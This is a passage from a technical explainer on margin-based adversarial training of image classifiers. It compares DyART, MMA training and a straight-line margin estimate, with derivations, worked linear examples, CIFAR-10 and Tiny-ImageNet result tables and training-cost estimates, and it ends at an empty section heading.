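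Logistic loss has no cut-off, but in their experiments on two synthetic clusters in the plane and two species from the Iris flower dataset, the budget acted much like a target. With adversarial training at budget ε, the margin quickly rose to ε and then grew much more slowly. We would expect this pattern if the loss enters its exponential tail once every example is classified correctly under attack. The theorems cover only separable data and linear classifiers, so they do not show that a deep network will reach its target on the training images, let alone on new ones.

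### What happens at the threshold

The hinge penalty falls continuously to zero at the target, where it has a corner. DyART's truncated exponential does not reach zero smoothly or even continuously. With α = 3 and a target of 16/255, it approaches

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\,e^{-3 \times 16/255} \approx 0.276$$

and then jumps to zero. With λ = 1000 and a batch of 256 images, a single image crossing the target lowers the batch loss by about 1.08, even if its margin has barely changed.

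This jump doesn't affect gradient descent, which uses only the slope. It matters only to a procedure that compares loss values, such as a line search that tries several step lengths and keeps the best, or to a person judging progress from the loss curve.

Under both penalties, the slope also jumps at the target, and this jump does affect training. A small error in the estimated margin can therefore switch an image's whole contribution on or off. Because training steps have finite size, images near the target will tend to cross it repeatedly.

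A squared hinge avoids this. Its penalty, $(\gamma - R)^2/2$ for margins R below the target γ, has slope $-(\gamma - R)$, so an image's weight equals its shortfall from the target and falls to zero as the margin approaches γ. The squared hinge also gives vulnerable images far more relative weight than DyART's exponential does. With a target of 16/255, an image with a margin of 2/255 has seven times the weight of one with a margin of 14/255, compared with 1.15 times for the exponential at α = 3.

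The disadvantage is that images close to the target receive almost no push. Cross-entropy and the updates for other images can easily outweigh it, so many images would probably stop short of the target. The weights are also small on this scale, at most 16/255, so λ would have to be about 16 times larger to give an image on the boundary the same weight as the ordinary hinge. The published DyART ablations all use the truncated exponential or its α = 0 limit, so they do not show whether the smoother threshold is worth these disadvantages.

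### Raising the target

Xu and colleagues trained DyART on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs in 200 classes, with several targets and the hinge slope (α = 0). Ding and colleagues did the same for MMA training on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in percent. Its last column gives the average margin in units of 1/255, with each margin capped at 16, estimated from the published accuracies by the trapezoid rule.

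| Method and data | Target | No attack | Attack at 8/255 | Attack at 16/255 | Average capped margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DyART, CIFAR-10, λ = 1000 | 16/255 | 85.10 | 54.78 | 21.55 | 8.65 |
| | 20/255 | 82.23 | 54.82 | 24.80 | 8.66 |
| DyART, Tiny-ImageNet, λ = 500 | 20/255 | 49.17 | 17.15 | 4.87 | 3.33 |
| | 24/255 | 48.27 | 18.00 | 5.56 | 3.40 |
| | 32/255 | 46.19 | 18.05 | 6.27 | 3.37 |
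| MMA training, CIFAR-10 | 12/255 | 88.59 | 43.42 | 11.45 | 7.42 |
| | 20/255 | 86.56 | 46.89 | 16.55 | 7.81 |
| | 32/255 | 84.36 | 47.18 | 18.91 | 7.81 |

Rows can be compared only if they share a method and dataset. The DyART results come from AutoAttack, while the MMA results come from PGD and transferred perturbations, which may miss some adversarial examples.

In every series, a higher target lowers ordinary accuracy and raises robust accuracy at 16/255. Robust accuracy at 8/255 improves at first and then levels off. For MMA training, raising the target from 12/255 to 20/255 increases robust accuracy at 8/255 by 3.47 points and lowers ordinary accuracy by 2.03 points. Raising it again to 32/255 lowers ordinary accuracy by another 2.20 points but increases robust accuracy at 8/255 by only 0.29. For DyART on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy at 8/255 levels off by a target of 16/255, since the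 next step up adds 0.04 points, or four images in 10,000.

The last column barely changes once the target is high enough. Between 0 and 16/255, a higher target mostly moves margin from some images to others, so fewer images end up with any margin and more end up with a large one. The uncapped average keeps rising in the MMA series because some of the extra margin lies beyond 16/255.

Some of this effect could arise because a higher target keeps more images in the margin update, which strengthens the margin term relative to cross-entropy. Xu and colleagues also trained the 20/255 network on CIFAR-10 with λ halved to 500, which allows a rough check. Its accuracy was 83.64% without an attack, 54.21% at 8/255 and 23.85% at 16/255. Halving λ recovered about half of the lost accuracy but kept most of the gain at the largest budget. The target therefore seems to have its own effect, although lowering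 λ can offset part of it.

These results also help explain why the target usually exceeds the budget at which people test the network. If both were 8/255, training would stop enlarging an image's margin as soon as it reached the test budget. Updates for other images could then shrink the margin below that budget, and margins on new images are usually smaller than on training images. The search for the closest boundary point may also miss a nearer one and so overestimate the margin. Ding and colleagues set the MMA target above the usual adversarial training budget because their method enlarges a margin only until it reaches the target. They didn't know the right value in advance, so they tried several. In these experiments, a target of two to three times the test budget achieved nearly all of the available robust accuracy.

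### When the target is too high

Some targets are too large for any classifier to meet on every image. If two correctly classified images from different classes are a distance D apart, the prediction has to change somewhere on the straight line between them, so their margins add up to at most D. If the target is more than D/2, at least one of the two images will fall short of it.

When both margins in such a pair are below the target γ, the combined hinge penalty is $2\gamma - (R_1 + R_2)$. This depends only on the sum of the margins, so a boundary that nearly touches one image is penalized no more than one halfway between them. A strictly convex penalty, such as the exponential or the squared hinge, is lowest at the halfway point. The shape of the penalty may therefore matter more when the target is too high.

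Accuracy can fall well before the target becomes geometrically impossible. According to Xu and colleagues, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) found that adversarial training enlarges margins more than necessary along adversarial directions, and suggested this as one reason why robust networks lose ordinary accuracy. The DyART results on CIFAR-10 fit that explanation. Raising the target from 16/255 to 20/255 lowers accuracy by 2.87 points, with no benefit for someone who cares only about attacks up to 8/255. But it also makes 3.25% more of the test images robust to attacks at 16/255, so the extra margin is not excessive for someone worried about those attacks. The ablation measures the lost accuracy but does not test whether unnecessary margin in particular directions causes it.

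Pushing too hard for margin can reduce robustness. When Xu and colleagues raised λ from 1000 to 2000 on Tiny-ImageNet, with a target of 20/255 and α = 0, ordinary accuracy fell from 43.90% to 42.21%. Robust accuracy also fell, from 17.47% to 16.55% at 8/255 and from 5.53% to 5.01% at 16/255. Accuracy dropped at every budget they tested, so the larger λ was no longer trading ordinary accuracy for robustness.

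Even so, a target that is far too high doesn't have to ruin training. At a target of 32/255, the MMA network kept only 0.81% of test images correct under attacks of that size, so unless margins were much larger on the training images, the cut-off exempted few of them. The network still reached 84.36% accuracy without an attack, whereas fixed-budget PGD training had collapsed at 24/255. Ding and colleagues describe MMA training as "ignoring" the part of the target that can't be reached. MMA training probably avoids the collapse because it places each training example at the image's current decision boundary, however high the target is, while PGD training moves every image by up to the full budget from the first step.

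MMA training and DyART measure a separate distance for each image but compare all of them with the same target. That target is therefore still a compromise between clear and ambiguous images, much like a single attack budget.

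## How can a network be trained on a distance that has no formula?

For a linear classifier, the margin is the logit margin divided by the length of the weight vector, which is easy to differentiate. A deep network has no such formula. Its margin is the size of the smallest perturbation that brings the logit margin φ to zero, and that perturbation has to be searched for. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, point out that this search is NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers, so nobody expects a method to solve every case quickly. Exact solvers exist for some kinds of network, but they are too slow for large ones.

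Even after the search finds the margin, training requires the margin's gradient with respect to the weights θ. In PGD training, the attacker's constraint, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, does not involve the weights, so Danskin's theorem justifies holding the worst perturbation fixed and differentiating the loss there. This does not work for the margin, which is the smallest ‖δ‖ that satisfies φ(x + δ) = 0. The weights enter only through this constraint, so the gradient of ‖δ‖ is zero when δ is held fixed. Ding and colleagues note that Danskin's theorem does not apply because the constraint changes with the weights.

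### A straight-line estimate

Elsayed and colleagues sidestep the search by treating the network as linear around each image. For a rival class k, they take the difference between the two logits at the image and divide it by how fast that difference can fall:

$$\tilde d_k(x) = \frac{z_y(x) - z_k(x)}{\|\nabla_x z_y(x) - \nabla_x z_k(x)\|_q}, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1.$$

Here p denotes the norm that measures the perturbation, and q denotes its dual norm, which gives the steepest possible fall per unit of perturbation. For ℓ2 distances the dual norm is also ℓ2. For ℓ∞ distances it is ℓ1, the sum of the absolute slopes, because the attacker can change every coordinate at once. In the linear example from the first section, with $w = (3, 4)$, $b = -5$ and $x = (3, 2)$, the denominator is 5 for ℓ2 distances and 7 for ℓ∞ distances. The estimates are therefore 12/5 and 12/7, which are the exact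 margins.

The estimate can be badly wrong when the function is curved. Suppose that moving an image by δ in its only vulnerable direction changes the logit margin to $1 - 0.5\delta - 0.5\delta^2$. The prediction flips at δ = 1, but the slope at the image is −0.5, so the estimate is 2. If the function were almost flat at the image, the estimate would be very large. Elsayed and colleagues add a tiny constant to the denominator and clip the loss to keep training stable in such cases.

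The loss now contains a gradient with respect to the input, so differentiating the loss with respect to the weights requires mixed second derivatives, which take a lot of memory. Elsayed and colleagues therefore treat the denominator as a constant during back-propagation, but recompute it at every forward pass. They trained on MNIST with and without this shortcut and found little difference in accuracy. With the shortcut, training took 20% to 60% longer than with cross-entropy.

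Xu and colleagues criticise this approach as inaccurate and computationally prohibitive, since it needs second derivatives. The shortcut largely solves the computational problem. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, Elsayed and colleagues compared the true class only with the rival that had the highest logit, and each step took about 1.6 times as much computation as with cross-entropy. The estimate remains inaccurate because it uses only the slope at the image.

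For CIFAR-10, Elsayed and colleagues chose targets of 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000, but in the run whose distances they plot, the average estimated distance in the input space was only about 100 on test images. The hinge would rarely have switched off at such targets, so we can learn little from these runs about how a margin loss behaves when its cut-off takes effect.

### Searching along one direction

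MMA training searches for an actual point on the decision boundary. For each image, it first runs ten steps of PGD, using as the radius the boundary distance it found for that image in the previous epoch. It keeps only the direction of the resulting perturbation and searches along it for the point where the logit margin, computed with a smoothed maximum over the rival classes, equals zero.

If PGD has already changed the prediction, the crossing lies between the image and the perturbed point. Otherwise the search extends further out, up to 1.05 times the target. Both cases use bisection, which tests the midpoint of the interval and keeps the half that contains the crossing. Ten bisections shrink the interval by a factor of 1,024. With a target of 32/255, the remaining uncertainty along the line is at most about 0.03/255, far less than the 1/255 step between pixel values. If there is no crossing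 within range, the image counts as having passed the target during training.

The direction causes much more error than the position along it. For a flat boundary in the ℓ2 norm, measuring along a direction 20 degrees off the shortest path overestimates the margin by 6%, and measuring 45 degrees off overestimates it by 41%.

Once MMA training has found the closest boundary point, it minimises the cross-entropy there. Ding and colleagues justify this by proving that gradient descent on the negative logit margin at that point increases the margin, given a suitable step size. Cross-entropy can replace the negative logit margin because its gradient has the same direction as that of the negative smoothed logit margin. For smooth networks and norms, they derive the margin's gradient explicitly. For networks with corners, such as those built from ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero),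 they prove the weaker claim that some direction in weight space reduces the loss at the closest point and thereby enlarges the margin.

Both results assume that the closest boundary point is unique, and the step size matters too. Suppose an image has one boundary at distance 1.00 on its left and another at 1.01 on its right. A large update might move the left boundary to 1.20 and the right one to 0.90. The loss at the original closest point would fall, but the margin would shrink from 1.00 to 0.90. A small enough step avoids this because the left boundary is still the closer one after the update.

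Ding and colleagues also found that training only on boundary points and misclassified images made the loss so flat around the images that PGD had trouble finding good directions. MMA training therefore also applies cross-entropy to the unaltered images, which gives the loss a slope that PGD can follow.

Ding and colleagues measured the improvement by comparing two sets of attacks at 8/255. Without the extra term, a network with a target of 32/255 kept 53.70% accuracy under PGD attacks on the network itself, but only 46.31% once they added perturbations made for other networks. PGD had missed adversarial examples within the budget, so a search built on PGD would probably miss nearby boundary points too. The extra term reduced the gap from 7.39 to 3.02 percentage points. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 86.11% to 84.36%, even though it rewards that accuracy. They attribute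 this drop to the stronger search, which puts more of the training effort into robustness.

### The exact gradient of the margin

MMA training moves the boundary in the right direction for each image, but the size of the push depends on how steep the network is at the boundary point. DyART instead uses the gradient of the margin itself. Let $\hat x$ be the closest boundary point to an image $x$, and let $R = \|\hat x - x\|_p$ be the margin. As training changes the weights, $\hat x$ moves, and the derivation of the gradient uses two facts about $\hat x$.

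The point always lies on the boundary, so $\phi(\hat x, \theta) = 0$ throughout. Differentiating with respect to time gives

$$\nabla_x \phi \cdot \hat x' + \nabla_\theta \phi \cdot \theta' = 0,$$

where a prime on $\hat x$ or θ means its rate of change. If the update raises the logit margin at the old boundary point, the point has to move somewhere lower to stay on the boundary.

The point is also the closest one, so no small movement along the boundary can shorten the distance. The logit margin must therefore fall fastest in the direction in which distance grows:

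$$\nabla_x \phi + \mu\, \nabla_x \|\hat x - x\|_p = 0, \qquad \mu > 0.$$

The gradient of a p-norm always has length 1 in the dual norm, so taking the dual norm of both terms shows that $\mu = \|\nabla_x\phi\|_q$. The rate at which the margin changes is then

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \nabla_x\|\hat x - x\|_p \cdot \hat x' = -\frac{1}{\mu}\nabla_x\phi\cdot\hat x' = \frac{\nabla_\theta\phi\cdot\theta'}{\|\nabla_x\phi\|_q}.$$

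The second equality uses the optimality condition and the third uses the boundary condition. The unknown movement $\hat x'$ has dropped out, so there is no need to work out how the closest point slides along the boundary. Because the result holds for any update θ′, it gives the gradient of the margin, and the chain rule gives the gradient of a penalty h:

$$\nabla_\theta h(R) = \frac{h'(R)}{\|\nabla_x\phi(\hat x,\theta)\|_q}\,\nabla_\theta\phi(\hat x,\theta).$$

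The numerator measures how much an update raises the logit margin at the boundary point, and the denominator measures how steeply the logit margin falls there. Their ratio is the distance the boundary moves. Training can treat $\hat x$ and the fraction in front as constants and back-propagate only through φ, so it doesn't need second derivatives or a gradient through the search.

In the linear example, the closest point in the ℓ2 norm is (1.56, 0.08). The gradient of $w\cdot\hat x + b$ with respect to $w$ is the point itself, and with respect to $b$ it is 1. Dividing by the steepness of 5 gives

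$$\nabla_w R = (0.312,\; 0.016), \qquad \nabla_b R = 0.2.$$

Differentiating the known formula $R = (w\cdot x + b)/\|w\|$ directly gives the same answer for $w$:

$$\frac{(3,2)}{5} - \frac{12\,(3,4)}{125} = (0.6,\,0.4) - (0.288,\,0.384) = (0.312,\,0.016).$$

The ℓ∞ version also works. The closest point is (9/7, 2/7) and the dual norm is 7, so the gradient is (9/49, 2/49) with respect to $w$ and 1/7 with respect to $b$. Differentiating the ℓ∞ margin directly gives the same gradient.

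Ding and colleagues had already derived an equivalent expression for smooth norms, a class that excludes ℓ∞. As printed, their proposition lacks a minus sign. In the linear example it gives (−0.312, −0.016) for $w$, and training with this value would shrink the margin. Their algorithm still moves the boundary in the right direction.

### When the formula holds

The derivation assumes that the image stays correctly classified, that $\hat x$ moves smoothly, and that φ is differentiable at $\hat x$ with respect to both the input and the weights. The ℓ∞ norm needs separate treatment because it is not differentiable where several coordinates tie for the largest change. Xu and colleagues handle it coordinate by coordinate and get the same formula with q = 1.

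The formula only requires a locally closest point, meaning one closer to the input than the boundary points around it. This makes the formula usable, since no practical search can guarantee finding the globally closest point on a deep network's boundary. But the gradient then only accounts for the distance to that piece of the boundary. If another piece is nearer, the distance in the formula can grow while the true margin shrinks.

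The assumption of smooth movement can also fail. As one piece of boundary retreats, another may become the nearest, making the globally closest point jump across the input space. Following a locally closest point avoids that jump, but such a point can disappear when two regions of the input space merge or separate. Xu and colleagues note that the speed typically goes to infinity when this happens, and they leave these events to future work.

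### What a frozen denominator leaves out

The direct calculation above also shows the error in Elsayed and colleagues' shortcut, which treats $\|w\|$ as a constant. This removes the second term and leaves a gradient of (0.6, 0.4) for $w$ and 0.2 for $b$.

Multiplying $w$ and $b$ by the same factor leaves the boundary where it is. A correct gradient should therefore be orthogonal to the direction (3, 4, −5), in which all three parameters grow in proportion. The true gradient passes this test:

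$$0.312\times 3 + 0.016\times 4 - 0.2\times 5 = 0.$$

The frozen gradient gives $0.6\times 3 + 0.4\times 4 - 0.2\times 5 = 2.4$, which wrongly implies that rescaling increases the distance. When the next forward pass recomputes the denominator, the distance is unchanged. Multiplying the weights and biases of a deep network's final layer by a constant has the same effect.

Part of each update is therefore wasted, but the rest still helps in this example. For very small steps of equal length, the frozen direction increases the margin 84% as much as the true one. In other cases, the frozen direction can reduce the margin. Suppose a classifier has one input, with $w = 1$ and $b = 1$, and the example is at $x = 2$. The boundary is at −1, so the margin is 3. The frozen gradient is (2, 1), and a step of 0.1 times this gradient moves the boundary to −0.92, which reduces the margin to 2.92. The true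 gradient is (−1, 1), and a step of 0.1 times that gradient increases the margin to 3.22.

The two cases differ in where the origin lies. The missing term would have counteracted the growth of $w$. Without it, $w$ grows too much relative to $b$, which pulls the boundary towards the origin. This helps when the origin is on the far side of the boundary from the training example, as in the example with two inputs, but hurts when they are on the same side.

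DyART also holds a denominator constant during back-propagation, but this does no harm. The term this removes is proportional to the logit margin at the point where the gradient is calculated, and DyART calculates it at a boundary point, where the margin is zero. At the original image in the linear example, by contrast, the margin is 12.

Computing the second derivatives would still leave the straight-line estimate unreliable, because training could then raise it just by flattening the network at the image. If the logit margin in the earlier curved example became $1 - 0.25\delta - 0.75\delta^2$, the prediction would still flip at δ = 1, but the estimate would double from 2 to 4. Freezing the gradient avoids directly rewarding this kind of flattening. MNIST accuracy alone isn't enough to determine which of the two errors matters more for robustness.

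### How FAB finds a boundary point

DyART adapts the Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack from AutoAttack. Croce and Hein designed it to repeat the following steps:

1. At the current point, FAB approximates the boundary with each rival class by a flat surface, using the same ratio of logit difference to dual norm as the straight-line estimate. It picks the nearest surface.
2. It finds the closest point on that surface to the current point, and also the closest point to the original image, while keeping all pixel values valid.
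3. It moves to a weighted average of the two, with a slight overshoot to help cross the real boundary.
4. If the network now misclassifies the point, FAB records the perturbation if it is the smallest so far. It then moves a tenth of the way back towards the original image and continues from there.

After the last iteration, FAB refines its best point with three quick steps along the line to the original image.

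FAB differs from DeepFool, an earlier attack that heads for the boundary by the shortest route from the current point, by also pulling each step towards the original image. Suppose the original image is at (0, 0), the current point is (2, 1), and the approximate boundary is the line $x_2 = 2$. The boundary point closest to the current point is (2, 2), at a distance of 2.83 from the image. The boundary point closest to the image is (0, 2), at a distance of 2. FAB's weighting rule gives (0, 2) a weight of one third, so without overshoot the next point is (1.33, 2), at a distance of 2.40 from the image. FAB can cap this weight to weaken the pull, because the flat approximation is reliable only near the current point.

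FAB has no step size to tune. Multiplying all logits by a positive constant doesn't change its result, because the constant cancels in the ratio, so large logits don't weaken FAB the way they can weaken PGD with cross-entropy.

The original FAB is too slow for training when there are many classes. Croce and Hein count two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration, but that backward pass must compute a gradient for every class. According to Xu and colleagues, this takes one back-propagation per class, or 10 on CIFAR-10 and 200 on Tiny-ImageNet. DyART smooths the maximum over rival classes, so it approximates a single boundary and needs only one back-propagation per iteration.

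### Are the points really the closest?

The optimality condition can be used to check a candidate point without knowing the true margin. In the ℓ2 norm, the line from the boundary point to the image should be parallel to the gradient of the logit margin. Xu and colleagues accept a point if the cosine of the angle between the line and the gradient exceeds 0.8 and the logit margin is within 0.1 of zero. For more than 90% of correctly classified images, the point passes. The cosine threshold still allows an angle of almost 37 degrees, which would overestimate the margin by 25% if the boundary were flat.

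The ℓ∞ norm, which DyART uses, needs a check on individual pixel values. At a closest point, each value that has moved by the full distance should have moved in the direction that lowers the logit margin. Every other value should have a slope of zero. If one did not, the attacker could move it further without increasing the ℓ∞ distance, lower the logit margin, and then shrink the whole perturbation. In practice Xu and colleagues require three things:

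- The logit margin is within 0.1 of zero.
- More than 90% of the fully moved values have moved in the right direction.
- More than 80% of the remaining values have a slope below 0.1.

After 100 iterations of FAB, about 85% of correctly classified images pass all of these tests. After 20 iterations, the points still pass the tests on the logit margin and on direction, but they barely meet the test on the remaining slopes. DyART uses 20 iterations during training and omits the slope test. About 95% of its points pass the other two tests, and it discards the rest.

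The slope test matters because a point can pass the other two tests and still be much too far away. In the linear example, the point (−1, 2) passes both, since it lies on the boundary and the only coordinate that changed moved in the right direction. Yet its ℓ∞ distance from (3, 2) is 4, more than twice the true margin of 12/7. Only the slope test rejects it, because the second coordinate has a slope of 4 but has not moved. The example only illustrates the tests, since FAB would not return such a poor point for a linear classifier.

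So DyART has an exact formula but evaluates it at approximate points. The formula's denominator is wrong at points that fail the slope test, because it adds up the slopes of all pixel values, while the derivation uses only those of the fully moved ones and assumes the others are zero. The update still pushes the boundary away at the point FAB found, which may be enough for training to make progress. Xu and colleagues take DyART's robust accuracy as evidence that the points are useful. This is reasonable, but the accuracy doesn't show how close the points are to the true nearest ones.

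The pass rates are only a rough guide. The thresholds of 0.1 depend on the scale of the logits. In the linear example, a logit margin of 0.1 corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of 0.02 from the boundary, and doubling the logits would halve that distance. The slope test also ignores the limits on pixel values. A fully black pixel can't become darker, so it may keep a non-zero slope even at the closest valid image.

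Batch normalisation, a common network component, adds a further mismatch. It uses statistics from the current batch during training but stored statistics afterwards, so the boundary during training differs slightly from the one an attacker faces later. Xu and colleagues replaced it when they measured the speed of the boundary, but kept it in the main DyART networks. With batch normalisation, DyART also needed a cap on the length of the gradient to train stably.

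### What the search costs

Xu and colleagues timed one training step for each of several methods on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18, a batch size of 128 and one graphics card. The table lists their timings, the relative compute that Elsayed and colleagues report, and an estimate for MMA training.

| Method | Time per step | Relative to ordinary training | Relative to ten-step PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
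| Ordinary training | 46 ms | 1 | 0.09 |
| Straight-line estimate | – | 1.2 to 1.6 | roughly 0.10 to 0.14 |
| PGD training, 10 steps | 531 ms | 11.5 | 1 |
| MMA training | – | roughly 17 | roughly 1.5 |
| DyART, 10 search steps | 743 ms | 16 | 1.4 |
| DyART, 20 search steps | 1,171 ms | 25 | 2.2 |

The figures for the straight-line estimate come from different networks and hardware, so its comparison with PGD is approximate. The computation for MMA training is estimated by counting passes through the network. On CIFAR-10, its search takes ten PGD steps and ten bisections, and each bisection needs one forward pass. The update then uses both the unaltered images and the boundary points. If a backward pass takes as much computation as one to two forward passes, MMA training takes 1.4 to 1.6 times as much in total as PGD training.

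At these speeds, 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 would take about 1 hour with ordinary training, 11.5 hours with PGD and 25 hours with DyART at its published setting of 20 search steps. Going from 10 to 20 search steps adds 428 ms to each DyART training step, or about 43 ms per search step, slightly less than a PGD step. If every search step takes the same time, everything else, including the optimality checks and the final update, takes about 315 ms regardless of the length of the search. Halving the number of search steps would therefore shorten a training step by only 37%.

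Both MMA training and DyART could use a different search, since neither theory depends on how the boundary point is found. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Walking on the Edge*, argue that attacks should be fast partly because adversarial training depends on them. Their boundary projection attack reaches the boundary quickly, then uses its remaining steps to move along it and shrink the perturbation. This suits a margin loss, which needs a boundary point close to the image.

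Ding and colleagues also compared MMA training with training on perturbations from Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), another minimum-distance attack. In the ℓ2 norm, the two methods produced networks that performed similarly. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search method, because the DDN network for CIFAR-10 was larger and its training used the unaltered image when a search failed, whereas MMA training leaves out the boundary term.

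## What happens to examples the network already gets wrong?

MMA training and DyART both push the decision boundary away from correctly classified images. A misclassified image is already on the wrong side of the boundary, and Ding and colleagues define its margin as zero. The margin stays zero when the weights change slightly, so its gradient is also zero and a penalty on the margin does nothing to correct the mistake.

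An untrained ten-class network gets about nine in ten images wrong, and the DyART network with α = 3 still misclassifies 14% of CIFAR-10's test images at the end of training. Every margin loss therefore needs a second rule for misclassified images.

### A distance that can turn negative

Elsayed and colleagues keep the hinge but use a signed distance. A misclassified image at distance d from the boundary has a margin of −d, so its penalty is γ + d, the distance to the boundary plus the target distance γ beyond it. In the linear example with $w = (3, 4)$ and $b = -5$, an image of the same class at the origin has a logit margin of −5 and a signed ℓ2 margin of −1, so with a target of 2 its penalty is 3.

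The straight-line estimate is automatically negative for a misclassified example, because its numerator is the true class's logit minus a rival's. If several rivals beat the true class, taking the maximum of the hinge terms selects the rival whose boundary is furthest away. This is sensible because the image must cross all of those rivals' boundaries to be classified correctly.

The penalty grows without limit as an image moves further onto the wrong side of the decision boundary, but its slope stays at −1. A badly misclassified image therefore has the same weight as one that is barely wrong, or one that is correct but short of the target. Cross-entropy with two classes, by contrast, has a slope with respect to the logit margin whose size is close to zero for confidently correct images, one half at the boundary and close to one for badly wrong images. As training proceeds, the images that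 are still wrong dominate the cross-entropy loss.

This difference could matter when some labels are incorrect. Elsayed and colleagues replaced up to 80% of the MNIST training labels with a random other digit. Even at 80%, the correct label is more than twice as common as any single wrong one, so the network can still learn it. At that noise level, their ℓ2 margin network reached 96.4% test accuracy, compared with 93.9% for cross-entropy. The ℓ∞ version did slightly worse than cross-entropy. The margin networks also applied the penalty at every hidden layer and added some cross-entropy, so the result can't be credited to the signed hinge alone.

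Elsayed and colleagues clip the margin term for stability. If clipping replaces values above a threshold with the threshold, an image whose value exceeds it gets no gradient from the margin term, and only the cross-entropy still trains the network to classify that image correctly.

### Cross-entropy for the mistakes

MMA training doesn't measure the distance to the decision boundary for misclassified images. Ding and colleagues split each batch by whether the network currently classifies each image correctly, and they apply ordinary cross-entropy, with a weight of 1, to the unaltered misclassified images. For a correctly classified image whose distance is below the target, the loss on the unaltered image has a weight of one third and the loss on its closest boundary point has a weight of two thirds.

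Neither the loss nor its gradient jumps when an image moves from one rule to the other. As a correctly classified image approaches the boundary, its closest boundary point approaches the image, so the two terms become the same cross-entropy. Their weights add up to 1, which gives the rule for a misclassified image. Because MMA training locates the boundary with a smoothed maximum, the terms merge slightly before the prediction changes, when the true class has a probability of one half.

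The objective that Ding and colleagues start from is discontinuous at the decision boundary. It adds a hinge penalty on correctly classified images to β times the cross-entropy on misclassified ones. With two classes, a target margin of 32/255 and β = 1, the loss on an image jumps from 0.13 to 0.69 when the image crosses the boundary and becomes misclassified. Replacing the hinge with cross-entropy at the boundary point removes both the jump and the need to choose β.

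### The DyART objective at the boundary

Xu and colleagues apply cross-entropy to every unaltered image and the margin penalty only to correct ones. For a batch of n images, of which the set $B^+$ is correct, the loss is

$$L = \frac1n\sum_{i\in B} \mathrm{CE}(x_i,y_i) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i\in B^+} h(R_i).$$

Strictly, $B^+$ contains the images whose smoothed logit margin is positive, so it leaves out a few correct images very close to the boundary.

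When a correctly classified image reaches the boundary, its penalty is $\lambda h(0) = \lambda/\alpha$, or about 333 with the published α = 3 and λ = 1000. If the image then becomes misclassified, it leaves $B^+$ and its penalty drops to zero. This mistake lowers the mean loss over a batch of 256 images by about 1.3.

As written, the objective therefore has a very poor minimum. A network that gives every class the same logit classifies nothing correctly by the smoothed measure, so its loss is only the cross-entropy of 2.3. A correctly classified image whose margin is below the target has a loss of at least 276. In the trained DyART network, about 65% of test images are correct with a margin below 16/255. If training images were similar, the average loss would be at least 179, far above 2.3.

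As with the jump at the target, gradient descent doesn't respond to this drop, and it is possible to remove it without changing any gradient. Subtract 1/α from the penalty of every correct image, including those beyond the target, and then keep the penalty constant from the target onwards:

$$\tilde h(R) = \frac{e^{-\alpha \min(R,\gamma)} - 1}{\alpha}.$$

This is negative for correctly classified images and zero at the boundary, matching the zero penalty for misclassified images. The table compares it with DyART's penalty and the signed hinge. All three use λ = 1000 and a target of 16/255, and the values exclude cross-entropy and batch averaging.

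| Position of the image | Signed hinge | Weight | DyART | Shifted DyART | Weight in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 8/255 from the boundary | 94 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, almost at the boundary | 63 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, almost at the boundary | 63 | 1 | 333 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct, margin of 8/255 | 31 | 1 | 303 | −30 | 0.91 |
| Correct, beyond the target | 0 | 0 | 0 | −57 | 0 |

The drop of 333 therefore comes from the choice of constant in the formula. It doesn't affect when Xu and colleagues stop training, because they decide that from robust accuracy on held-out images.

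### A sudden loss of weight

No constant can remove the drop in the margin term's weight, from its maximum for an image that is barely correct to zero for one that is barely wrong.

Suppose the vulnerable image from the earlier two-image example has reached the boundary, where its weight is 1, while the safer image has a margin of 14/255 and a weight of 0.85. The vulnerable image's distance changes at a rate of 1 − 0.85 × 1.2, or −0.02, so it barely moves. Once it crosses, its own term disappears and only the safer image's term remains. The rate becomes −1.02, which moves the vulnerable image deeper into the wrong class about fifty times as fast. With the signed hinge, the rate would be −0.20 on both sides of the boundary.

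Cross-entropy still pushes the network to correct the misclassified image, but probably only weakly. Near the boundary, the margin term lowers the loss by almost 4 for every 1/255 of distance gained. For two-class cross-entropy to match that at the boundary, the logit margin would have to change by nearly 8 over the same distance. A network with that slope throughout would have a logit margin of about 63 on an image only 8/255 from the boundary.

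### Why DyART needs a burn-in

If the network misclassifies most images, the margin term acts on only a small minority of the batch, but its updates can also affect the other images. DyART therefore starts with a burn-in period of ordinary training, ten epochs in the published setting, before it adds the margin penalty.

Xu and colleagues report that DyART trains successfully after a burn-in with a learning rate of 0.1. With a small rate such as 0.001, accuracy on unaltered images sometimes drops very low at first, and training then fails. They say the method needs decent initial accuracy, and they recommend the larger rate.

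The loss of weight at the boundary could explain such a collapse. Once an image is misclassified, its margin term no longer counteracts the margin updates from other images, which makes further mistakes more likely. The network could end up predicting one class everywhere. No margin penalty would then apply, because the correctly classified images would have no boundary nearby and the misclassified ones would be exempt, so only cross-entropy would remain to correct the errors.

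This explanation is untested, and a jump in the learning rate is a simpler possible explanation. If the main phase starts at DyART's usual learning rate of 0.1 after a burn-in at 0.001, the steps become a hundred times larger just as a strong new loss term is added. Recording the number of correctly classified images and the predicted classes during a failed run would help to distinguish the two explanations.

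MMA training needs no separate burn-in because it applies ordinary cross-entropy to each image until the network first classifies it correctly. At the start, that includes most images. Each image then moves to the margin part of the loss, and returns to cross-entropy if the network misclassifies it again. The signed hinge doesn't strictly need a burn-in either, since it covers misclassified images from the first step. However, Brooks and colleagues found that adding one improved accuracy under one of their two attacks.

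Brooks and colleagues also write DyART's loss differently. Xu and colleagues divide the sum of margin penalties by the batch size, n, whereas Brooks and colleagues divide it by the number of correct images, m. Dividing by n keeps each correct image's weight fixed, so the margin term grows as the network improves. Dividing by m instead multiplies each weight by n/m, which is about 1.2 when 85% of the images are correct but 10 when 10% are. If the code follows the formula, each correct image gets the most weight when the network is least accurate, which makes a burn-in even more important. If a collapse did begin, each newly misclassified image would increase the weight on the images that were still correct.

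### Should training perturb misclassified images?

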